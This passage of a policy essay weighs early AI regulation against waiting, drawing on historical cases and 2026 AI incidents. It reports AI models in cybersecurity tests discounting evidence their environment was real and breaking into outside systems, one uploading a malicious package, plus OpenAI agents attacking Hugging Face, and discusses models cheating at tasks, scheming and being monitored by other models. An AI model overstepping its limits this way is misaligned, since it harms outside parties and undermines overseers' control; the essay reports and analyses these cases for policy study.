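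Researchers have begun to test some of the feared harms directly, with mixed results. One fear is that AI will help untrained people carry out dangerous biological work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

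This supports the critics' view that a frightening scenario may prove wrong when tested in practical work. It also weakens the case for restricting those models on this ground. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If researchers divided 153 people equally, and half of those without AI would be expected to succeed at a task, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to 72 percent with AI, but only about a 25 percent chance of detecting an increase to 60 percent. The trial also involved novices, so it can't show how much AI would help experts, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

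Another fear is that AI agents will do serious damage outside the limits people set for them. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

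Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had behaved badly and that the setup was not solely to blame. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

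These incidents support the planners because they show that an AI system can harm outsiders simply by persisting with a task when it should have stopped, even if it doesn't want to escape or gain power. They don't show that a model would resist being shut down or try to take control. People also connected the models to the internet by mistake, so better-designed tests would have prevented much of the trouble. And Anthropic was assessing its own models, an arrangement that worries Casper and colleagues.

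On Sunstein's scale, the biology result justifies further trials with newer models and more skilled people. The break-ins justify requiring companies to isolate their tests properly and report failures, because the harm has occurred several times and at more than one company. Even prof serious could accept those requirements as a response to near misses. A ban on superintelligence would need different evidence, about far more capable systems that people cannot stop.

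## When rules written for future harms do damage

A rule written to prevent a future danger can do damage even when the danger is real, so critics of early regulation don't have to show that the danger is imaginary. If the danger never comes, the rule has no benefit to offset the damage.

### How an early rule goes wrong

Legislators can write rules for the wrong danger. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. ChatGPT, which has no single use, appeared nineteen months later, and lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. Forecasters have made similar mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened by then, while most observers were surprised when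 flattering chatbots seemed to feed some people's delusions.

A rule can also stop people from learning by trial. Over more than two decades, developers improved self-driving cars by testing them in gradually more realistic traffic and using the data to build the next version. If governments had demanded proof of safety before any car went on the road, developers could not have collected the data they needed to prove it.

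Compliance often has a fixed cost, which large firms bear more easily. If a rule costs every company €300,000 a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of €3 million and 0.001 percent for one with €30 billion. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, gives the example of a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the major platforms, stopped operating in the state in 2025, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. Dickinson presents this as a harm of premature regulation, but the law is named after a Mississippi teenager who died by suicide after an online extortion scheme, so the example shows the effect of fixed costs and has little to do with speculation.

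Rules also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Dickinson describes how American agencies must go through so many procedures to change a rule that they often don't try, which lawyers call **ossification**. They issue informal guidance instead, which is quicker but gives the public less say.

Delay also does harm, though the people harmed seldom know what they missed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers. Finally, a rule that limits who may build a technology gives more power to those still allowed to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the most serious problem with many proposals for controlling AI.

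### The argument for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to turn models into useful products and people then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around them.

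The essay's main target is **nonproliferation**, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licenses to build it, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If superintelligence is coming, such policies look attractive, since a government can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. If it isn't coming, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, they make ordinary dangers worse:

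- When many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it everywhere. Computer worms spread this way in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.
- Defenders lose tools. If developers train models to refuse to look for software bugs, the people who maintain hospital or power systems can't use them to find and fix their own, while determined attackers train models without such limits.
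- Only researchers inside a few companies can study the most capable models closely, so fewer people look for safety problems.
- A government that relies on keeping AI scarce has little to fall back on if someone steals a model or a rival country builds one.

They also doubt that nonproliferation can work for long, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model with a given level of ability keeps falling.

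Their alternative is **resilience**, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It involves acting before the harm occurs, but mostly at the point where someone would do the damage. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. The same approach would make biological weapons harder to build by controlling the materials and equipment.

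Most of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help however AI develops. The exceptions are measures that spread AI more widely, such as encouraging competition and open-weight models. They admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they don't think governments can find a compromise that works whether or not superintelligence arrives.

Suppose each AI developer has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, independently of the others. If one developer supplies everyone, there is a 5 percent chance that a failure affects everyone. With ten equal suppliers, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 40 percent, but each failure affects only a tenth of users, and there is practically no chance that all ten fail in the same year. On average, 5 percent of users are affected either way. A society that can recover from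 losing a tenth of its AI systems, but not all of them, should prefer ten suppliers.

If a single failure is enough to kill everyone, because the system escapes and nobody can stop it, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent with ten developers and 5 percent with one. The better policy therefore depends on whether the harm from a failure is proportional to the number of people using the failed system. This basic conflict remains even though real developers aren't independent, since they copy one another's methods, and a monopolist might be more careless than a firm with rivals.

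The best reply to the case for resilience is that some harms may be irreversible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices plunging, but they recovered within the hour and regulators then introduced new curbs on trading. An irreversible harm would leave no chance to recover and fix the rules afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so this policy is unusually hard to reverse.

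They have since stated more clearly when their argument might fail. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He said people should take the possibility seriously, though he wasn't very worried about it.

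In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organization whose work will include measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues still expect capable models to remain widely available and write that resilience "must become central", but they also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

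The camps therefore disagree less than they did in 2025, and much of their remaining disagreement depends on something people can observe. So far, the rejected papers suggest that AI can't yet do open-ended research, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed suggests that AI already helps a great deal. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions also looks doubtful. They expected AI not to do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, but by 2026 AI forecasters were matching or beating the best human forecasters.

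### Britain's red flag laws

Critics of regulation often cite the British law that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Parliament passed it in 1865, about twenty years before anyone sold a gasoline car. It was meant for traction engines, steam-powered machines that weighed up to 14 tons and hauled loads or pulled plows.

The feared harm was real. The engines had been on the roads for years, and Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows peers discussing engines that frightened horses and roads too narrow for them to pass. Hansard also records that in 1883 an MP was still complaining about frequent accidents in which horses took fright, including one a few days earlier involving an excursion party in Derbyshire.

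The 1865 law was partly meant to help engine owners. An earlier act had let a government minister ban engines wherever local authorities considered them dangerous, and the Earl of Hardwicke, who introduced the new bill in the House of Lords, said that this had almost put a stop to "a valuable mode of traction". The new law removed that power. In exchange, it cut the speed limit from 10 miles an hour to 4 in the country and from 5 to 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead. Some peers thought this too lenient, as did a member of the House of Commons who, according to Hansard, tried to block the bill because he thought engines would ruin the roads.

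By 1877 experience had shown that some of the law's details were bad. Colonel Chaplin, who wanted to replace the law, told the Commons that the flag was "an useless precaution" and that witnesses had described it frightening horses. He also complained that the law forced owners to use wheels that did unnecessary damage to the road, although engineers had since designed better ones. Yet according to Hansard, he also said manufacturers all agreed that the use of engines had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before. Manufacturers had an interest in saying so, but the law clearly hadn't stopped people from using the engines.

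Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walking attendant and the low speed limits, which applied to cars when they arrived. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* repeats the common story that the flag lasted until 1896, which the magazine Motor Sport corrects. The first car in Britain was a Benz imported in 1888, according to Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic*. Autocar estimates that by 1895 the country had perhaps six cars and no British manufacturer. A new law in 1896 exempted vehicles under three tons from these rules and let them go up to 14 miles an hour.

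The damage to the car industry therefore lasted eight years at most, from the first Benz to the new law. Historians disagree about whether the old law caused even that delay. Some think it stifled the industry, while others think it hardly mattered, because Britain had cheap coal and excellent steam engines and so less reason to develop anything else. The industry caught up quickly, at least in its number of car makers. Britain had 334 between 1895 and 1904, slightly more than France.

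Opponents could stop a vehicle without any national law. One MP recalled a steam carriage that ran near Glasgow in the 1830s. The road's trustees raised the carriage's tolls, then covered the road with broken stone. The stone shattered its wheels every day until a boiler burst under the strain and killed the passengers.

The red flag law is weak evidence against speculative regulation because Parliament was dealing with real machines and real accidents. Its mistake was to keep applying rules for 14-ton engines to light cars for years after the difference was obvious. Governments could repeat this mistake with AI, for instance by keeping a computing-power threshold after it is no longer a useful guide.

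### Nuclear power

Nuclear power licensing comes closer to regulating a speculative harm. The US Congress set up a licensing system in 1954, before any commercial reactor was running. People knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what radiation could do, but nobody had seen a large power reactor fail. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people, but could not determine how likely it was.

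In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of building an American reactor rose from roughly $600–$900 per kilowatt of capacity for those begun in 1967 to roughly $1,800–$2,500 for those begun in 1972. Reactors still under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost $1,800–$11,000 per kilowatt. Safety rules changed repeatedly in this period, and builders had to alter plants they had already started.

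It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than to reactor hardware. The containment building, which is meant to contain radiation after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that. In recent projects, workers have been up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected.

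Regulators may still be partly responsible, because a plant may need more supervisors to satisfy inspectors. Comparisons between countries are more useful. Lovering and colleagues found much milder cost increases in France and falling costs in South Korea. Both countries also regulate reactors, but their builders repeated a few standard designs, while American utilities often ordered custom ones. American utilities also faced high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. The most reasonable conclusion is that changing rules during construction was expensive, but that licensing by itself doesn't have to be.

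Restricting nuclear power can cause deaths. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that closing German reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution as coal plants ran more. That figure depends on a model of what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Even if it is several times too high, the closures killed more people each year than have been shown to have died from radiation at Fukushima. The government was responding to a real accident, but it gave too little weight to the danger of burning more coal.

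### Drug approval

The United States began to require safety tests for new drugs in 1938, a year after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. It strengthened the rules in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. In both cases, people had already seen that new drugs could cause serious harm, although no one knows how dangerous a particular new drug is until someone tests it.

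The thalidomide case is also an example of a rule protecting people from a danger nobody had foreseen. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), delayed its approval partly because she was worried about nerve damage. The delay kept it off the American market until doctors elsewhere discovered the birth defects.

Testing delays good drugs as well as bad ones. Suppose a regulator takes an extra year over each of 100 drugs. If 95 of them are good and each would have saved 100 lives that year, 9,500 people die because of the delay. If each of the other five would have killed 1,000 people before doctors noticed, the delay saves 5,000 and does more harm than good. If each would have killed 3,000, the delay saves 15,000 and is worthwhile. Drug regulators, like aircraft regulators, have a reason to be too slow, because hardly anyone can identify the people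 who died waiting.

The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year afterward. The law was probably not the only cause, because the decline had begun before 1962 and the number also fell in Britain.

Better evidence comes from a later change. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, which made approvals faster. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. So the earlier delays had done considerable harm, and Congress reduced it by funding more reviewers instead of abolishing the tests.

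Critics can fairly cite this case as evidence that a cautious regulator may cause deaths that nobody notices. But it also shows the importance of a good test. A drug company can give a medicine to a few hundred volunteers and record the results, while nobody knows how to run a small, safe trial of an AI system that might be able to escape it.

### Late lessons and false alarms

Acting late can also do damage. The European Environment Agency collected examples in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. In one of the worst, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers' health, but Britain didn't limit the dust in factories until 1931 or fully ban asbestos until 1999. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims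 and €19 billion in costs. In 1965 doctors had good reason to suspect that asbestos caused a rare cancer but had not yet proved it.

The second volume covers leaded gasoline. In 1924, a year after it went on sale, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the lead additive. Companies suspended sales, then resumed them in 1926 after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The committee wanted further studies, but for decades the industry paid for most of the research. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, when the United States cut the use of lead in gasoline. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

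There was already evidence of both dangers when the first warnings came. Deane had seen sick workers. Everyone knew lead was a poison, so people disagreed mainly about whether the small amounts in exhaust were harmful. These cases support acting on early evidence that is strong but incomplete, but they give much less support for acting before there are any victims.

The agency also chose its cases because the warnings had proved right, so they can't show how often warnings are right. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner addressed this in a chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched for dangers that critics had called false alarms and found 88. They accepted only four as cases in which a government had acted against a danger that turned out not to be real:

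- the swine flu epidemic that American officials feared in 1976
- saccharin, a sweetener suspected of causing cancer
- food irradiation, as a danger to consumers
- southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that officials feared would return in 1971

Hansen and Tickner rejected some of the other cases because the danger turned out to be real, and others because scientists hadn't settled the question or no government had acted on the alarm. They also rejected cases in which critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and cases in which the real complaint was that avoiding one risk had created another.

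Hansen and Tickner's review shows that many popular stories about needless panic are wrong or unproven. But its figure of four false alarms in 88 cases can't be treated as a general rate, because the 88 were cases that critics had happened to write about, and nobody has counted all the warnings that governments acted on. Unsettled cases may yet turn out to be false alarms. The review also excluded cases where one risk replaced another, which is one of the main ways regulation does damage. Closing German reactors wouldn't count as a false alarm under its definition, since reactors can melt down. Tickner has long advocated the precautionary principle, and a reviewer with the opposite sympathies might have sorted the same list differently.

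Two of the four cases also show that the size of a mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes. The FDA proposed a ban on saccharin in 1977, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label until 2000, so sweetener users lost little. In 1976 more than 40 million Americans received a vaccine for a flu epidemic that never came, and it seems to have given several hundred of them Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. So preparation, in this report's sense, can also do harm, even when it forbids nothing.

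### What AI rules have cost so far

The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law, has barely begun to have the effects that critics fear. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who receives welfare benefits. Their developers must assess risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed them until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

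The delay happened partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. This supports the critics' complaint that lawmakers had regulated before they knew what compliance should involve. But most of the harms were not speculative. In the Netherlands, tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of welfare fraud, relying partly on an algorithm that scored their risk.

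Narayanan and Kapoor object to the high-risk categories for a different reason, which is that risk can vary more between tasks within a field, such as insurance or hiring, than between fields. One program might reject applicants automatically, while another only turns scanned forms into text. They also warn that if a law treats every decision as either fully automated or not, companies have little reason to develop better kinds of partial oversight. They don't regard these as arguments against regulation in general, and note that clear rules can encourage people to adopt a technology, as a law recognizing electronic signatures did for online commerce.

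Estimates of the Act's cost vary widely. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Researchers who had worked on the cost study behind that prediction replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that it had misused their figures. They said the highest costs applied only to companies that were not already doing any of what the Act required, and many firms keep records and test their products anyway. Both sides were predicting the effect of a draft, not measuring actual costs.

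The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, offers firmer evidence. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third of the available apps left because of the law, while the number of new ones fell by half. This large effect suggests that critics are right to worry about products that are never released. But the study doesn't put a value on the privacy that people gained, and many of the apps that left had few users. A rule about personal data may also affect a maker of small apps quite differently than a safety rule would affect a company that spends billions of dollars on AI.

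### Whether the law should chase technology

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that lawmakers should mostly leave new technologies alone. When they write a special law for each one, he says, they end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that officials can't gather the scattered, changing knowledge they would need to write good detailed rules. He adds that regulated companies have the most to gain from influencing the rules, and the money to do it, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else.

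Dickinson argues that older, more general laws already cover most of what people fear. Someone who uses AI to commit fraud has still committed fraud, and someone injured by a careless company can still sue. Courts can adapt these principles case by case as they learn what the technology does. He doesn't rule out new laws, but wants them to be "rare, modest, and general".

This seems right for many uses of AI. With a general law against fraud, lawmakers don't have to predict new models or amend the law when one comes out. The red flag laws went wrong in the way Dickinson would expect.

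His approach is weaker against harms like those from asbestos and leaded gasoline, because a court can act only after someone has suffered harm, found out who caused it and brought a case. American asbestos workers could sue, and eventually won so many cases that the largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. But the diseases take decades to appear, so by then the companies had exposed millions of people. With leaded gasoline, nobody could show which driver or refinery had poisoned a particular child.

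Lawsuits also can't do much to deter a harm that exceeds what the responsible company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, so society would gain from spending anything up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If liability is its only reason for caution, it won't spend $11 billion to prevent the disaster.

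## Preparing early without restricting early

One proposal that might satisfy both planners and critics is for governments to prepare now and restrict AI only when agreed signposts appear. They would already know what to do if the danger came, and if it never did, they would have spent some money but forbidden very little. The proposal works only if someone notices the signposts in time and is willing to act on them, which didn't always happen in 2026.

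### Ranking the measures

The table lists eight measures, roughly from the least burdensome and easiest to reverse to the most burdensome and hardest to reverse. The order is a judgment, because nobody has measured the burdens on a common scale.

| Measure | What it involves | Cost if the danger never comes | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Officials track what AI models can do | Salaries and computing time | Very easily |
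| Incident reporting | Companies tell officials about serious failures | Staff time | Easily |
| Research | Governments pay for work on safety and testing | The money spent | Easily |
| Response drills | Officials and companies rehearse an emergency | A few days' work per drill | Very easily |
| Disclosure duties | Companies publish safety plans and test results | Staff time, legal risk, some lost secrets | Easily, but published secrets stay public |
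| Testing duties | Companies submit models to outside testers | Fees and delays | Less easily, once testing firms depend on the work |
| Licenses | Companies need permission to build or release a model | Lost products and less competition | With difficulty |
| Bans | Nobody may build the technology | All its benefits | With difficulty, especially under a treaty |

How burdensome a measure is depends on its details and timing. Safety research would be much more expensive if companies had to spend a third of their AI research budgets on it, as Bengio and colleagues propose. A ban on something nobody can build yet imposes little burden, provided it doesn't also stop useful research, but the burden grows as the technology gets closer.

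In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak shares Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that limiting access to powerful AI concentrates power. Barak, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, wants restrictions to address "specific measurable risks". He thinks safety research and better defenses against cyberattacks and engineered viruses would help in most futures.

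### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be especially reluctant to do something they can't undo. Suppose a dam would be worth 10 but permanently flood a valley. The valley has a 30 percent chance of turning out to be worth 30, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Building now gains 1 on average (10 − 0.3 × 30), so it looks worthwhile.

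If the government waits until it knows what the valley is worth, it will build only in the 70 percent of cases where the valley is worth nothing, and gain 7 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 6 more than building now, minus whatever the delay costs. Economists call this extra amount **quasi-option value**.

Critics can use the argument for keeping options open against early rules, because rules are hard to repeal and evidence about AI is arriving quickly. Planners can use the same argument against building dangerous AI, because nobody can take back a model that has copied itself across the internet. The argument doesn't settle whether a rule or a new AI system would close off more options.

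An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a restriction costs 30 and completely prevents a loss *L*, and there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. Restricting now costs 30 whether or not it is. If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the danger is real. Let *w* be the chance that a real danger gives warning in time. With a warning, the government restricts at that point and pays 30. Without one, it suffers the whole loss. If there are no false warnings, waiting costs on average

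0.1 × [30*w* + (1 − *w*)*L*]

If *L* is 100 and *w* is 80 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 4.4, much less than 30. Waiting would be better here even if there were never any warning, because a 10 percent chance of losing 100 is an average loss of only 10.

If *L* is 2,000, waiting costs 42.4, so restricting now is better. Waiting would be better only if *w* were above about 86 percent. If *L* is 20,000, *w* would have to be almost 99 percent.

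Much of the dispute about AI is therefore about *w*. Suppose two officials agree that the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real and would cause a loss of 2,000. One who thought a warning was 90 percent likely would wait, while one who thought it was 80 percent likely would restrict. The probability of the danger still matters. If it were 5 percent, waiting would be justified when *w* was above 71 percent. If it were 20 percent, *w* would have to be above 94 percent.

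The example also shows why critics might want to pay for preparation. Suppose better monitoring raised *w* from 80 to 90 percent when the possible loss was 2,000. Waiting would then cost 22.7 instead of 42.4, and the government would no longer need an early restriction costing 30. The better monitoring would be worth buying at any price below 7.3, the difference between 30 and 22.7.

Planners have a reason to make restrictions easier to lift. Suppose a government could quickly repeal a mistaken restriction, so that the loss was only 10 when the danger wasn't real. The average loss from restricting now would then be 12, and waiting would be better only if *w* were above 95 percent.

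False warnings make waiting less attractive. If a fifth of harmless cases also set off a warning, and the government restricted AI each time, the loss from waiting would rise by 5.4. The example also assumes that a late restriction works as well as an early one, which is optimistic if companies have already built the technology.

### How likely a timely warning is

A warning is useful only if there is a visible sign of danger, someone reports it, decision-makers accept that it matters, and they act before the harm occurs. If each step is 95 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 81 percent, which is below the 86 percent needed to justify waiting when the possible loss is 2,000.

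Barak expects to see warning signs before a catastrophic loss of control. Current models sometimes cheat at a task or ignore common-sense limits, but they rarely pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore use one model to monitor another with little fear that the two will conspire. Barak accepts that more capable models might start to scheme, and that testing for this will become harder.

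The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 gives some evidence about each step. The sign was very visible because OpenAI's agents carried out tens of thousands of actions. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Decision-makers had been slower to respond. Fortune (2026) reported that they had often dismissed earlier predictions of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist, and that some security experts had thought only a real accident would prompt them to act.

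This suggests that a clumsy attack on a capable company is likely to give warning. It is weaker evidence about a system that is trying to hide, or about an attack on an organization without security experts.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

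Karnofsky's main example concerns biological and chemical weapons. The "tripwire" is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education but no special expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Before releasing such a model, the developer has to make sure that even determined users can't get the advice, and store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

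This was meant to appeal to both sides. People who thought the ability would arrive soon could expect strong safeguards soon, while those who doubted it would ever arrive could expect companies to do little more than run tests. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published such policies, and sixteen companies had said they would.

Testing whether a model has reached the tripwire turned out to be hard. The ideal experiment would be to give novices a model and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it, so evaluators mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous.

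Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's safety goals are now public but not binding, and the company promises to publish a report on its models'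 risks every three to six months.

The ambiguity explains why the thresholds didn't persuade other companies and governments to act, but competition better explains why Anthropic stopped promising to pause. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

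Karnofsky had warned that voluntary promises wouldn't stop companies from racing toward large profits, and suggested "escape clauses" that would release a company if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. The commitments did achieve something while they were practical to keep. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons, and it began using them in May 2025.

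OpenAI's record is also mixed, since it may have ignored one signpost but acted on a later one. Its original policy was to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk even with safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI didn't answer directly when asked whether they had. About a month later, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026).

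Some planners conclude that signposts don't work because people get used to them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tripwires that people might have set in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its makers. It argues that models have since crossed or nearly crossed all of them without causing a pause. But nobody made those commitments in 2020, and it is easy to choose tripwires after seeing what happened. Some may also have been bad tripwires, since a model can deceive someone in a test without being able to do much harm.

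Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can also discourage cooperation. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When players didn't know where the threshold was, or how bad the disaster would be, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would then do and what resources they had set aside. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they didn't act. The registry would make it harder to redefine a signpost quietly, but someone independent would still have to decide whether a company had reached it. Mengesha also notes that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility,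 and that officials stop getting useful information from the system if nobody keeps funding it.

### California's SB 53

California took a different approach with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 after vetoing the broader SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the law is meant to ease an "evidence dilemma", much like the one Collingridge described, by making companies produce evidence that can guide later policy.

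Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, with thresholds they choose themselves. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. The law protects whistleblowers and requires confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

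SB 53 belongs with incident reporting and disclosure in the ranking. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that the law doesn't require independent audits, create a dedicated regulator, or forbid anyone to release a model.

The law's first major test went badly. At a hearing in August 2026, a state official said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. About 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. The public found out because OpenAI and outside investigators chose to reveal the details.

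The attack fell outside the law because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

- injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model
- injury or death after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

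The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. LawAI concludes that only the last category could apply, and that the attack might meet parts of it but probably not all.

The definition defeats much of the law's purpose, because reports mainly about disasters that have already happened do little to improve the chance of a timely warning. A definition that covered near misses would help more and add little work, since OpenAI had to investigate the attack anyway. OpenAI itself has asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the narrower version a mistake.

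It is too early to judge the rest of the law, which took effect in January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027. But other states have already copied the approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting.

### Planning what a government must be able to do

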